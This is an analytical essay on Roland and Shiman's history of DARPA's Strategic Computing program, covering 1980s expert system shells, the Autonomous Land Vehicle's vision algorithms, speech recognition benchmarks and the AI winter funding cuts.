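# Expert systems, vision and speech in Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing

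## Why did no general-purpose expert system shell emerge?

Strategic Computing was a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 in pursuit of machine intelligence. It paid for research on chips, AI and parallel computers, which divide a task among many processors, and for military applications that were meant to use the results. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman tell its story in *Strategic Computing* (2002).

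Part of the AI money went to expert systems, programs that solve problems in one field with knowledge collected from its specialists, often written as if-then rules. According to Roland and Shiman, existing systems ran about 2,000 rules at 50 to 100 rules a second. DARPA's planners wanted cooperating systems that would run 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second, which meant fifteen times as many rules and 120 to 240 times the speed. Strategic Computing was already paying for faster parallel computers that could plausibly provide the speed, but the rules had to come from people.

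MYCIN, a medical diagnosis system from Stanford, took 20 person-years to reach 475 rules, or about 24 rules per person-year. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years. A faster computer would barely reduce this figure because it shortens only the test runs, and most of the time goes on interviewing specialists, turning their answers into rules and finding out which rules are wrong. The work must also be repeated for each new field.

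The MYCIN rate is probably too pessimistic, though. In an endnote, Roland and Shiman mention GASOIL, a 1986 system with 2,500 rules that took one person-year. At that rate, the target would have taken twelve person-years, which DARPA could easily have afforded. The two rates differ by a factor of about a hundred, and MYCIN's presumably includes the time spent working out how to build such a system at all. So the labor of writing rules alone doesn't explain why DARPA missed the target.

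A large rule base is also hard to manage, and the difficulty grows faster than the number of rules. Fikes and Kehler (1985), in *The Role of Frame-Based Representation in Reasoning*, warned that as rules multiply, their interactions become harder to understand, and the rules become harder to debug and control. Going from 2,000 rules to 30,000 multiplies the possible pairs of rules by about 225. In most of those pairs, the rules never affect each other, but the designer has to know which ones do.

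### Can an expert system be generic?

DARPA hoped to avoid starting afresh in each field by using a shell, a reasoning program to which the buyer adds the knowledge. Strategic Computing's 1983 plan described "generic software systems" largely independent of any application. The phrase "generic expert system" is Roland and Shiman's own. Saul Amarel, who directed DARPA's computing office from 1985 to 1987, objected that it is a contradiction in terms, since expert systems imitate experts and nobody is an expert in everything.

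The authors reply that people are generic expert systems in another sense. A person can learn a way of thinking, such as deductive logic, and then the knowledge a particular job requires. Likewise, a machine could start with an inference engine, the part of an expert system that draws conclusions, and be given a knowledge base of facts and rules later.

This reply assumes that the method of reasoning and the knowledge can be cleanly separated, which Amarel doubted. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give the example of a payroll program that contains a good deal of tax law. A programmer who wanted tax advice from it would have to recode it, because its designers fixed in advance how it would use that law. They keep the term "knowledge-based" for systems with an explicit knowledge base and "some flexibility" in its use, which is much less than DARPA was asking for. Amarel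 said there was "no single universal mechanism for problem solving", and that the right mechanism depends on what one knows about a problem and how one represents it. If so, a shell should work well in fields that resemble the one it came from and badly elsewhere.

Amarel acted on this view. He favored designs suited to classes of problems, along with tools for carrying a design from one area to another, and he played down shells. Roland and Shiman suspect that this is why DARPA's two shell contracts got so little attention while he was in charge.

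### What IntelliCorp promised

Both contracts went to young companies near Stanford. Ronald Ohlander, DARPA's manager for AI, had fifty proposals for expert systems research and chose Teknowledge to build the general tool. Lynn Conway, a senior DARPA manager, insisted on a second contractor, so Ohlander added IntelliCorp. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who had led the development of expert systems, had helped found both firms.

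IntelliCorp already sold a shell called the Knowledge Engineering Environment (KEE). In 1984 DARPA gave the company $1,286,781 to develop it into a far more capable shell with a long list of features. Three of the ideas behind these contracts need explaining, partly because Roland and Shiman get one of them wrong.

Inheritance involves no learning, although Roland and Shiman describe it as "internal learning from the knowledge already embedded". KEE stored its knowledge in frames, records that each describe a thing or a class of things, with slots for attributes such as color and weight. Inheritance passes slots and their contents down from a class to its subclasses and members. Fikes and Kehler, who both worked at IntelliCorp, give the example of a truck. The designer has entered only that Truck 1 belongs to the class of huge grey trucks and weighs 15,000 pounds. The designer has also written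 a rule that puts any truck in the class of big non-red trucks if it weighs over 10,000 pounds, has at least ten wheels and is not red. KEE follows the class links and finds, from what the designer entered about the classes, that Truck 1 is a truck, is grey and has at least sixteen wheels. The designer has specified that physical objects in this knowledge base have only one color each, so Truck 1 is not red and the rule applies.

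The slip matters later in the chapter, where Roland and Shiman include inheritance among the things no shell could yet automate. KEE was automating it in 1985, and Stefik (1979) had described a Stanford program, the Unit Package, with several modes of inheritance built in.

The Unit Package also casts doubt on the book's account of KEE's origins. Roland and Shiman say KEE evolved "in a straight line" from DENDRAL, Feigenbaum's chemistry program, through MYCIN and EMYCIN, which was MYCIN without its medical knowledge. Fikes and Kehler never mention EMYCIN. They cite the Unit Package as an earlier frame system and note that KEE's word for a frame is "unit". *The business machine in biology* (Stevens, 2022), which draws on Feigenbaum's papers and an interview with him, traces KEE to MOLGEN, a Stanford project that helped molecular biologists plan experiments. Mark Stefik and Peter Friedland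 wrote the Unit Package for MOLGEN, while EMYCIN came out of a parallel project.

Stanford had produced two shells of different design, one organized around rules and the other around frames, from work in two different fields. The book instead describes a single line of programs growing steadily more general, which makes a universal shell look like the natural next step. The actual history fits Amarel's view rather better than DARPA's.

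Truth maintenance, another item in the contract, is a form of bookkeeping and does not test whether anything is true. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes the usual arrangement, in which a problem solver draws inferences and a separate component records them. Suppose a program assumes that a pressure gauge works, takes a high reading from it and concludes that a valve should close. If the gauge turns out to be broken, the program has to withdraw that conclusion and any others that depended on the gauge working, but keep the rest. *The ATMS Manual* (Myers, 1989) describes the same process as passing on the effects of an inconsistency.

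The simpler kind of truth maintenance works with one set of assumptions at a time. Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* explains that the assumption-based kind can keep several sets at once, even if they contradict each other. That is useful for comparing two plans that cannot both happen, and IntelliCorp had promised DARPA a tool that could handle multiple hypothetical situations.

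A program that reasons under uncertainty assigns degrees of belief to its conclusions. MYCIN did this with certainty factors. If a rule carries a factor of 0.7 and the program is 0.8 sure that the rule's condition holds, the conclusion gets 0.56. A second rule that supports the same conclusion at 0.5 closes half of the remaining gap to 1 and brings the total to 0.78. This is reasonable if the rules draw on separate evidence, but if both rest on the same symptom, the program counts it twice. That error is easy to miss among thousands of rules. DARPA wanted Teknowledge's shell to reason under uncertainty, and also paid the University of Massachusetts and General Electric to study the problem.

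### What the two companies delivered

Teknowledge's shell, ABE, was meant to surround other programs and let them work together. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who ran the project, compared it to the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he said organizes what lies beneath it. DARPA first budgeted $1,813,260 for two years, but the contract signed in August 1985 was for $1,763,137. In October 1986 Allen Sears, the DARPA officer in charge, asked for another $5.4 million to continue the work for 24 months. IntelliCorp also got a second phase, and a separate DARPA order gave it another $2.8 million between 1985 and 1989, partly for military applications.

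The table sets the main promises beside the results that Roland and Shiman report, with the date for inheritance from Fikes and Kehler.

| Shell | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KEE | Compare several hypothetical situations | Later versions of KEE could do this |
| KEE | Justify its conclusions | Later versions recorded and explained their reasons |
| KEE | Inheritance | Already in KEE by 1985 |
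| KEE | Combine these with truth maintenance, default reasoning, planning, a blackboard (a shared data store) and distributed problem solving | A prototype, OPUS, had "substantial portions" of the agenda; no finished tool had all of it |
| ABE | Import existing software and link programs in different languages | Late and incomplete; developers still had to do much of the joining themselves |
| ABE | Run on different kinds of machine | Too ambitious as planned |
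| ABE | Serve a wide range of applications | Used in prototypes for the military; no commercial sales |

The entry on ABE's military uses leaves out a conflict between the book's text and one of its endnotes. In the text, Roland and Shiman say that Teknowledge could not produce a version that would work on the program's applications. The endnote quotes a DARPA funding paper of September 1989, which says that two application projects had tested ABE's objectives and validated them "to the point possible". One of these was the Pilot's Associate, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. DARPA had an interest in reporting success and worded the claim carefully, but at least one project was using ABE.

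Calling KEE a failure understates how well it did. Stevens lists Northrop, NASA and AT&T among its users. Manufacturers Hanover Trust, a New York bank, used KEE to build a currency trading system. KEE supplied the reasoning machinery, but the bank still had to spend several months interviewing its traders to produce the system's 350 rules.

### Why the pieces would not join

Roland and Shiman offer several causes, and some of them explain much more than others.

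The dispute over programming languages explains the least. Teknowledge had written ABE in LISP, the usual language of AI research. General Motors, a major investor in the company, wanted its expert systems in C, which was much more widely used commercially. DARPA's second contract ruled out paying for a translation, though the agency's draft plan of May 1983 had promised to support C. Teknowledge eventually translated ABE with other money. All this surely hurt sales. But according to an endnote, developers could already write modules for ABE in C, and a translation would not have supplied the abilities that the LISP version lacked.

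Inexperience is a better explanation, at least at Teknowledge. Its research division had never built software this complex. The division stalled, went through a painful reorganization, and closed when the DARPA money ran out. Hayes-Roth took responsibility. Roland and Shiman overstate the case a little by writing that Teknowledge had no product "out the door" when DARPA chose it. They had just described M.1, a shell that the company had produced for the IBM personal computer and priced at $12,000. IntelliCorp had a commercial product and, in Richard Fikes, a research leader with a solid reputation, but it ran into much the same trouble.

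Fikes left IntelliCorp in October 1987, shortly after a new office director, Jack Schwartz, made clear that DARPA would not support the shells beyond their current contracts. According to the book, Fikes's researchers then each worked on their own part of the problem and nobody connected the parts. The book bases this on an interview with one employee, Paul Morris, but another, Conrad Bock, did not remember any loss of focus. IntelliCorp had already written its final report on the first phase before Fikes left, and in it he claimed only "substantial portions" of what DARPA had asked for. His departure probably made things worse, but it can't be the main cause.

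The remaining obstacle, integration, looks like the real one. A team can build a feature such as inheritance or truth maintenance without thinking much about the others, but it can't combine them that way. If Truck 1 has sixteen wheels only by default for its class, and someone then reports that it has eight, the program has to withdraw the inherited value, the conclusion that Truck 1 is a big non-red truck, and any plan that relied on that conclusion. To make this possible, the inheritance component must pass its inferences, and the reasons for them, to the truth maintenance component. If the program also reasons under uncertainty, a change in the evidence may weaken a conclusion without overturning it, and each component has to handle that as well.

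Specialists outside the two companies found the same difficulty in joining just two components, a problem solver and a truth maintenance system. De Kleer devoted a separate paper to a protocol between them, so that the advantages of the truth maintenance system would not be "accidentally lost". Six years later Paulokat (1992), in *(A)TMS in Expert Systems*, still reported "a lot of problems" in practical attempts to join the two. IntelliCorp had promised to join about a dozen components, for any field a customer might bring.

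Scale was another problem. According to Fikes and Kehler, the designers of STAR-PLAN, a satellite diagnosis system that Ford Aerospace was building with KEE, kept large rule collections manageable by dividing the knowledge among "guardians". Each guardian watched one component of the satellite and typically had only 10 to 20 rules, so each expert could work on a small set of closely related rules. This was a sensible solution, but the divisions came from the structure of a communications satellite and from the way human operators handle faults. KEE made it easy to express such divisions once someone had thought of them, but someone would have to work out different ones for another field.

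### The custom systems that worked

The most successful expert system in Strategic Computing, FRESH (the Force Requirements Expert System), was built for one customer, the Navy. It tracked the readiness of the Navy's ships in the Pacific and helped the fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor assign them. The Navy set the requirements. The developers worked in a test bed near the operational headquarters, with the same incoming data, and naval officers tried each version and told them what was wrong with it. A first prototype was installed in June 1986. By 1987, Roland and Shiman write, FRESH was doing in ninety minutes what usually took the staff fifteen hours. They don't say which tasks these were or how they were timed, so the tenfold gain is best taken as a rough figure. The Navy's routine use of the system is stronger evidence of its success.

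CASES, a companion system for comparing American and hostile forces, started in August 1987, nearly a year late. According to Hayes-Roth, its prototype used ABE. Shells and custom systems therefore overlapped, since developers could start with a general tool and then fit the result to a particular commander's needs.

A third naval system illustrates what can happen when developers cannot do that fitting. Carnegie Mellon University built the Combat Action Team, which assessed threats to a carrier group, but its researchers had no security clearance. They had to guess what information the Navy would put into the knowledge base, and they tested their work with false data. Whenever the Navy sent the system back for improvement, it first removed everything classified. Roland and Shiman call this arrangement hardly ideal. Anyone who writes a universal shell is in nearly the same position, because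 they must also design for knowledge they have never seen. The Navy found the system useful in exercises in 1986, but it could not keep up with events in real time.

American forces used DART, one of these military tools, to plan transport during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. It is often said to have repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years, which is the largest claim made for any of the tools. The claim comes from DARPA itself, so it is weak evidence for the size of the savings. DART was also built for one kind of planning, so it was not a general-purpose shell.

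### Hayes-Roth's retreat

Hayes-Roth revised his expectations in a 1987 encyclopedia article, which Roland and Shiman quote. He gave the program's current goal as 10,000 rules or more, with an increase in speed of at least two orders of magnitude. They treat this as a general scaling back, but the two targets changed by different amounts. If he was starting from the same 50 to 100 rules a second, a hundredfold increase means 5,000 to 10,000, not far short of the original 12,000, whereas the target for the number of rules had fallen by two thirds. DARPA still expected the fast machines but had become much less confident about filling them with knowledge.

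In the 1992 edition he made no predictions about speed. He wrote instead that the field lacked both a precise account of which problems rule-based systems can solve and a theory of how to organize knowledge so that such systems could grow and remain intelligible. As a result, nobody could say in advance where a shell would work, and there was no good reason to think that methods that worked with 2,000 rules would work with 30,000.

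Two years later Hayes-Roth and Neil Jacobstein wrote in an article that knowledge-based systems had won a "permanent and secure role in industry", but that the current technology had "no hope" of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence. Feigenbaum, who had strong reason to defend the first generation of expert systems, conceded that they had proved narrow, brittle and isolated.

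## Why did speech recognition advance while vision fell short?

Strategic Computing's planners expected faster computers to help with machine vision and speech recognition as well as expert systems. By late 1992, DARPA's contractors had speech recognizers with vocabularies of 20,000 words. Vision had advanced much less, and DARPA had canceled the showpiece of its vision work, a robot truck, four years earlier.

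### From pixels to a road

A color camera gives a computer a grid of numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. To steer a vehicle using these numbers, a program has to decide which points show the road and then work out where the road lies in three dimensions. A single image isn't enough to determine distance, because a dot in the picture might be a pebble nearby or a boulder much farther away in the same direction. The program has to make some assumption about the world to choose between them.

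David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) described how a machine might go in stages from cues such as edges, shading and texture to a sketch of the visible surfaces, and then to whole objects. According to Roland and Shiman, his theory and the promise of faster machines suggested to many researchers that standard algorithms would soon let a computer understand what it saw.

DARPA estimated that its vehicle would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. Computers in 1983 ran 30 to 40 million, so the planners needed a machine 250 to 3,300 times as fast, and it had to fit in 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt. The new parallel computers might reach that speed, but it was much less clear what program they would run.

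### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a fiberglass box ten feet high on eight wheels. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager behind it, had asked vision researchers for a reasonable schedule and then, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, and he accepted a compromise they still thought was too hard.

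DARPA soon added an extra demonstration, for May 1985. The vehicle drove 1,016 meters along a road near Denver in 1,060 seconds. It steered by its camera for 870 meters (86 percent of the distance, above the required 75 percent) and used a stored map for the rest. Roland and Shiman count this as a success, but their figures give an average speed of about 3.5 km/h, below the 5 km/h requirement reported in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985).

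Lowrie and his co-authors, who worked for Martin Marietta, acknowledged how little the test proved. They wrote that the two demonstrations of 1985 needed no major breakthroughs, but that the later ones would need a vision system that could reliably model complicated natural terrain over thousands of images.

Roland and Shiman describe four road-following algorithms, each of which failed somewhere. *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987) explains that these algorithms handled only the last step, converting road edges in the image into positions on the ground. A separate step found the road by color. Pavement looked darker than the dirt beside it in the red image and brighter in the blue one, so subtracting blue from red made the boundary stand out. The whole cycle took just over two seconds, and at top speed the vehicle could travel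 18 meters between images.

The University of Maryland's vanishing-point method worked out which way a road runs from the point where its parallel edges seem to meet in the distance. The method worked in the laboratory, but on the test track it sometimes calculated a road that folded back under itself.

Martin Marietta replaced it with the flat-earth method, which assumes the road lies in the same plane as the ground under the wheels. Each line of sight from the camera meets that plane at one point, so the calculation is quick. The method gives wrong distances on hills and when the vehicle's body rocks. If the camera is 3 meters up, a point on the road that appears 10 degrees below the horizontal is 17 meters ahead. An uncorrected tilt of 2 degrees changes the result to 14 or 21 meters, depending on the direction of the tilt.

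The hill-and-dale method assumed that the road had a constant width. The program measured the width close to the vehicle, where the flat-earth method was accurate enough, and then raised or lowered each farther pair of edge points until the road was equally wide there. This worked better than the flat-earth method on slopes. On curves, though, the program had to match the right points on the inner and outer edges, and it could not represent banking. The assumption failed at intersections, where the road widens. Even on a straight road, a small error in finding the edges made the program infer a hill that didn't exist.

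Maryland's zero-bank method added the constraint that the road doesn't tilt sideways. According to Roland and Shiman, this solved the problem with curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, so Martin Marietta postponed it until the second phase of the project.

Of the four, only zero-bank needed a faster computer. The others failed where the road did not have the shape they assumed. All four depended on the color step, which had trouble with shadows, low sun, patches of new tarmac and dirt on the road. Turk and his colleagues had another color method that coped better with shadows in bright sun, but "Red minus Blue" was the most dependable overall.

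The vehicle did improve. In October 1986 it reached 20 km/h on a clear stretch of road and, in separate runs, steered around obstacles for the first time. At its formal demonstration in November 1987 it again reached 20 km/h, averaged 14, and steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8. The 1985 schedule had called for obstacle avoidance on a 20 km/h run in 1986. The vehicle began avoiding obstacles on time, but a year later it still did so at well below that speed. Cross-country driving, the goal for 1987, went better. That summer a team from Hughes tested its own planning software on the vehicle, which drove around gullies, bushes and rocks on a route the software had chosen from a digital map. Roland and Shiman call this the first drive of its kind.

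### Deadlines and a rival vehicle

DARPA had also meant the vehicle to be a test bed for university research, but it signed the contracts in the wrong order. MIT, for example, got its vision contract in August 1985, three months after the first demonstration. Martin Marietta had to start with what it could buy, and the demonstrations then left little time for anything risky. Its engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration. Outside researchers also found the vehicle hard to use because it was in Denver and its computers did not at first run Unix, the operating system most of the researchers used.

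(Roland and Shiman write that the vehicle had logged 100,000 miles by April 1986. This can't be right. At 10 km/h, the top speed that it had demonstrated by then, the distance would take about 16,000 hours, which is more than there are in the year and a half that the vehicle had existed.)

Ohlander, DARPA's manager for AI, had expected trouble of this kind and wanted a vehicle that researchers ran themselves. In May 1985 Carnegie Mellon proposed converting two Chevrolet vans for less than $1.2 million, and three more for other laboratories at $265,000 each. Budget cuts left only one, Navlab. It moved at 10 centimeters a second in early tests, but the researchers were under no pressure to set records and could try methods that might fail.

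Ohlander also drafted a plan to integrate the research. In each area of AI, one contractor would combine the others' components into a "new generation system", test it without the pressure of demonstration deadlines, and pass it to a military application about every two years. Carnegie Mellon took this job for vision, but the other contractors used different machines, languages and conventions, and their laboratory software tended to work badly outdoors. Carnegie Mellon decided it was easier to write its own. Amarel had little faith in Ohlander's plan and encouraged the university to concentrate on Navlab. Still, Martin Marietta received a path planner and an obstacle detector from Carnegie Mellon in 1986.

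The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin Marietta's work but called the program "too much demo-driven". His university had a competing vehicle, so he was not a neutral judge. But his criticism is easier to believe because Lowrie and colleagues had warned from inside Martin Marietta in 1985 that the program would become shortsighted unless research stayed on the general, long-range problems.

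DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed. Few researchers came, and many of those interested mainly wanted images to take back to their laboratories, so lack of access can't have been the whole problem. The test bed would have cost $3–4 million a year, and the army, its intended customer, had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

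### Speech and the program DARPA had dropped

Speech recognition started from a worse position than vision. DARPA funded it in the 1970s but withdrew in 1976 because progress seemed too slow. Yet two Carnegie Mellon systems from that decade already used much of what later worked. Dragon modeled speech as a hidden random process, and Harpy introduced beam search, in which the program follows only the most promising interpretations. Roland and Shiman date the revival to 1978 and 1979, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT concluded that the sounds of speech were much easier to analyze than they had believed.

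The hidden Markov model became the prevailing method of speech recognition in the 1980s. It represents each speech sound as a short chain of states, such as a beginning, a middle and an end. At each moment, the model has some probability of staying in the same state and some probability of moving to the next, so the same model can fit slow and fast speakers. Each state also makes some sound measurements more likely than others. The states are "hidden" because the program must infer them from the measurements. Researchers train the model on recordings with known transcripts, adjusting the probabilities to make those recordings as likely as possible.

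This can't separate words that sound alike, such as "right" and "write". For those the program needs an n-gram model, which estimates from a large body of text how likely each word is after the one or two words before it. The recognizer then looks for the words with the highest value of

P(sound | words) × P(words)

where the hidden Markov model supplies the first factor and the n-gram model the second.

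Suppose someone says "turn right", and the sound model gives both "right" and "write" a probability of 0.3 (the numbers here are invented). In the training text, "right" follows "turn" 8 times in 100 and "write" follows it once in 10,000. "Turn right" then scores 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024 and "turn write" scores 0.3 × 0.0001 = 0.00003, which makes "right" 800 times as likely. After "please", "write" might well be the more likely word.

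Nobody has to interview an expert or write a rule about turning. More recordings and text improve the estimates, and a faster computer can search more possible sentences.

### Did the recognizers reach 10,000 words?

In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that recognized 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. By 1987 it could recognize 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy, though processing a sentence took ten times as long as saying it.

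That accuracy depended heavily on restricting what people could say. *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (1990) gives results for Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx on a 997-word task under three grammars. Sphinx got 96 percent of words right when the grammar allowed an average of 20 possible words at each point, and 94 percent when it allowed 60. Accuracy fell to 71 percent when any word could follow any other.

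Strategic Computing's original plan set a much larger target of 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Roland and Shiman write that 10,000-word systems for any speaker, with natural grammar and moderate noise, were running by the end of the program, and that speech results exceeded the plan's numerical targets. Their endnote cites an interview with Victor Zue, an MIT speech researcher, who said 40,000-word systems existed by the mid-1990s. Zue had been skeptical of the original target, so he had no obvious reason to overstate the progress.

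DARPA's tests support only part of this. Pallett (1992) writes in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* that research had focused for several years on two tasks, Resource Management and air travel information. Resource Management, on which Carnegie Mellon had tested Sphinx, had a vocabulary of roughly 1,000 words, and the air travel systems typically had vocabularies of fewer than 2,000. Plans for a large-vocabulary test were then only about a year old.

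The results of that larger test arrived in late 1992. *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1993) reports a lowest word error rate of 5.3 percent with a 5,000-word vocabulary. With 20,000 words, the rates ranged from 15.2 to 27.8 percent, so even the best system got about three words in twenty wrong. These speakers were reading newspaper text into a microphone close to the mouth. With other microphones, including a speakerphone and a telephone handset, error rates on the 5,000-word task were between 17.7 and 38.9 percent. Some developers had consistently declined to report results for such recordings.

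DARPA's contractors therefore exceeded the vocabulary target, but the claim about natural speech in moderate noise overstates what they achieved. It is also doubtful that they met the target for noisy speech. By 1987 Texas Instruments had a system on F-16 fighters for pilots to test, but it recognized 200 words, not 500.

### Language

Roland and Shiman say that work on understanding language also beat its targets. The systems they describe were useful but narrow. IRUS, from the research company BBN, let naval staff at Pearl Harbor question a computer in ordinary English. The book gives IRUS's 1986 vocabulary as 5,000 words in one place and 4,500 in another. PROTEUS, from New York University and Systems Development Corporation, read naval reports of equipment failures, starting with air compressors.

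Both projects could rely on a narrow subject with its own vocabulary, much as the custom expert systems did. Ralph Grishman, whose comments Roland and Shiman used to revise this part of the book, concluded after a 1995 evaluation that many applications still needed programs that performed better and were easier to adapt to new subjects.

### Why the results differed

Roland and Shiman attribute the difference mostly to computing power and algorithms. They write that more power made a significant difference in speech recognition and that linguistics supplied useful concepts. In vision, machines could process the incoming data, but nobody had algorithms that could interpret the images with human speed and accuracy.

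This fits the technical papers fairly well, apart from the zero-bank method, which a faster computer would have helped. The credit to linguistics needs some qualification, because an n-gram model only counts words and so contains very little linguistics. But the designers of Sphinx did add knowledge about speech to their hidden Markov models, including special models for common short words and for the way neighboring sounds change each other.

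The book has less on shared tests in speech, and their importance here is an inference from the technical record. Notes from the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) show that Sphinx's developers trained it on recordings of 105 speakers from the Resource Management collection and tested it on 150 sentences from 15 speakers, drawn mostly from DARPA's standard test material. Other laboratories could train and test on the same collection. Bell Labs' *Acoustic Modeling for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (1989) reported that several systems were getting 90 to 95 percent of words right on a 1,000-word task of similar difficulty. When one of them did better, researchers had a fair chance of finding out why. Roland and Shiman describe no equivalent for vision, where the public measure of success was how far and how fast one vehicle drove on one test track.

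Management probably mattered less than the story of the vehicle suggests. DARPA organized speech the same way as vision, and in speech Carnegie Mellon and Texas Instruments were able to combine other contractors' work into working systems. Components are easier to combine when everyone uses similar statistical models and can measure whether a new component lowers the error rate.

The tests were also easier for speech recognition than for vision. A recognizer could get one word in twenty wrong and still count as a success, while one misreading of the road could put an eight-ton vehicle in a ditch. Speech researchers mostly worked with clean recordings, and their lowest error rate more than tripled when the microphone changed. Martin Marietta's engineers had to work with a road in Colorado that changed from day to day with the weather.

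Carnegie Mellon's next vehicle, Navlab II, drove at up to 62 miles per hour on the highway in the 1990s. It used neural networks, an approach Strategic Computing had largely passed over. Like the speech recognizers, these networks learned from examples.

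## Did the AI winter stop the work, or had the ideas already failed?

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it both fall. The one that began in the late 1980s ran through the second half of Strategic Computing, so it is an obvious possible cause of the program's failures. But several things went wrong between 1986 and 1988, and some had little to do with AI.

### The cuts of 1986

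The trouble started in December 1985, when President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts to eliminate the deficit. He exempted military personnel and his missile defense program, so the rest of the Defense Department had to cut more. The combined budget of the two DARPA offices that ran most of Strategic Computing fell from $244.5 million in January 1986 to $169.4 million in July.

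AI lost much less funding than parallel computing did. According to Roland and Shiman, Strategic Computing's AI budget for 1986 dropped from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, then rose to $22.9 million the next year. The budget for parallel computers dropped from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million and kept falling. Spending on expert systems grew during the cuts, from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988.

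AI researchers did lose out indirectly, through cuts to parallel computing. Stephen Squires, who ran that work, cut funding for his prototype machines by less than 4 percent and for everything else, including programming tools and general software, by 86 percent. DARPA also bought fewer of the new machines for its contractors, and the teams working on the robot truck and the naval systems never got the ones they expected.

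### The collapse of the LISP machine

Many AI laboratories and companies used LISP machines, computers designed to run the LISP programming language. The market for them collapsed in 1987, because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun had become powerful enough to do the same work for less money. DARPA had been buying LISP machines for its researchers at the wrong time, but Roland and Shiman say the agency recovered quickly.

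This was a disaster for the manufacturers, but it is weak evidence of whether the programs were any good, because a laboratory could move its software to a workstation and carry on. The slow progress of start-ups such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp is more relevant. Their investors had expected products much sooner, and some of the disappointment spread to AI in general.

Companies kept buying tools for building expert systems, however. In Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), the editors of a trade newsletter estimated that American sales of these tools rose from $67.5 million in 1988 to $80.5 million in 1989. Sales of tools for mainframes, the large central computers that many companies already owned, doubled to $22 million. The editors called their method "less than scientific". They also announced that the AI winter was over, perhaps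 because they depended on the industry for their readers. But they acknowledged that several toolmakers had gone out of business in 1987 and 1988, and they expected more trouble for those that relied on LISP.

In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes the 1980s boom as a government-funded bubble and its aftermath as the "real AI Winter". DARPA helped inflate the bubble. Roland and Shiman report that Strategic Computing was to raise the agency's yearly support for AI from $14 million to $44 million, and one observer warned that DARPA risked having more money than scientists.

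### Schwartz's case against AI

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987. Roland and Shiman give the month as November in their chronology and September in their text. September fits better, because Richard Fikes left IntelliCorp in October, apparently after learning what Schwartz intended.

Schwartz had already argued in an encyclopedia article that AI had found no "unifying principles of self organization", meaning principles that would let a machine organize its own knowledge in many different fields. In his view, expert systems worked because their designers had narrowed the problem and then programmed cleverly for it. The designers of a medical program might write excellent rules about infections and still learn nothing about scheduling ships. He thought AI might need many separate systems, each imitating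 one kind of reasoning.

Amarel, Schwartz's predecessor, had similar doubts about general-purpose systems but responded by funding more specialized ones, whereas Schwartz concluded that DARPA should spend its money elsewhere.

He also argued that AI's algorithms did not scale: they worked on small problems but broke down on large ones. A program that planned by trying every sequence of actions, with ten possible actions at each step, would have to check 100,000 sequences to plan five steps ahead and 10 billion to plan ten. A computer a thousand times as fast would let it look only three steps further ahead. Real programs used rules of thumb to skip most of the sequences, but those rules usually came from knowledge of the particular problem, so Schwartz's complaint about clever programming applied to them too.

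Schwartz did not rule out machine intelligence, but he thought that computers were still too slow for it and that researchers lacked the basic concepts. More money would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second. He compared AI research to rowing to the moon, which no number of galley slaves could do, however hard they were beaten. If researchers lacked an idea, he said, "you can't create it by a crash program".

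This led Schwartz to a general view of how DARPA should choose what to fund. Under what he called the "swimmer" model, the agency picks a goal, such as machine intelligence, and pursues it whether or not conditions are favorable. Under the "surfer" model, it looks for a technology that is already advancing quickly and adds its money to that. Schwartz preferred the surfer model because DARPA was small. An IBM official had told him that IBM spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes, while Strategic Computing's largest annual budget was $132 million.

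Waiting to fund a technology until it is gaining momentum makes sense for an agency with a small budget, but somebody has to pay for the earlier research. The speech systems that DARPA gave up on in 1976 already contained methods that worked ten years later, and an agency that strictly followed this approach would probably never have funded those systems.

Schwartz was also not neutral about parallel computing. He had devised a key part of the Ultracomputer, a parallel machine at New York University, and had first dealt with DARPA when he applied for Strategic Computing money to develop it. In 1984 he had chaired a government panel that endorsed the agency's work on parallel computers. This background is a reason to be more careful with his judgment that parallel computing deserved the money instead of AI, though it doesn't make his criticism of AI wrong.

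### What he cut and what he kept

The AI and robotics budget of DARPA's computing office fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million by 1989. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. Schwartz allowed the contracts for the two expert system shells, KEE and ABE, to continue, but without full funding.

DARPA's cuts during the AI winter were selective, and some kinds of AI got more money. Schwartz raised the budget for speech recognition, where researchers were developing standard tests, and for Carnegie Mellon's Navlab. He also started to fund neural modeling, which drew on the way brains work, and a machine learning program that included research on neural networks.

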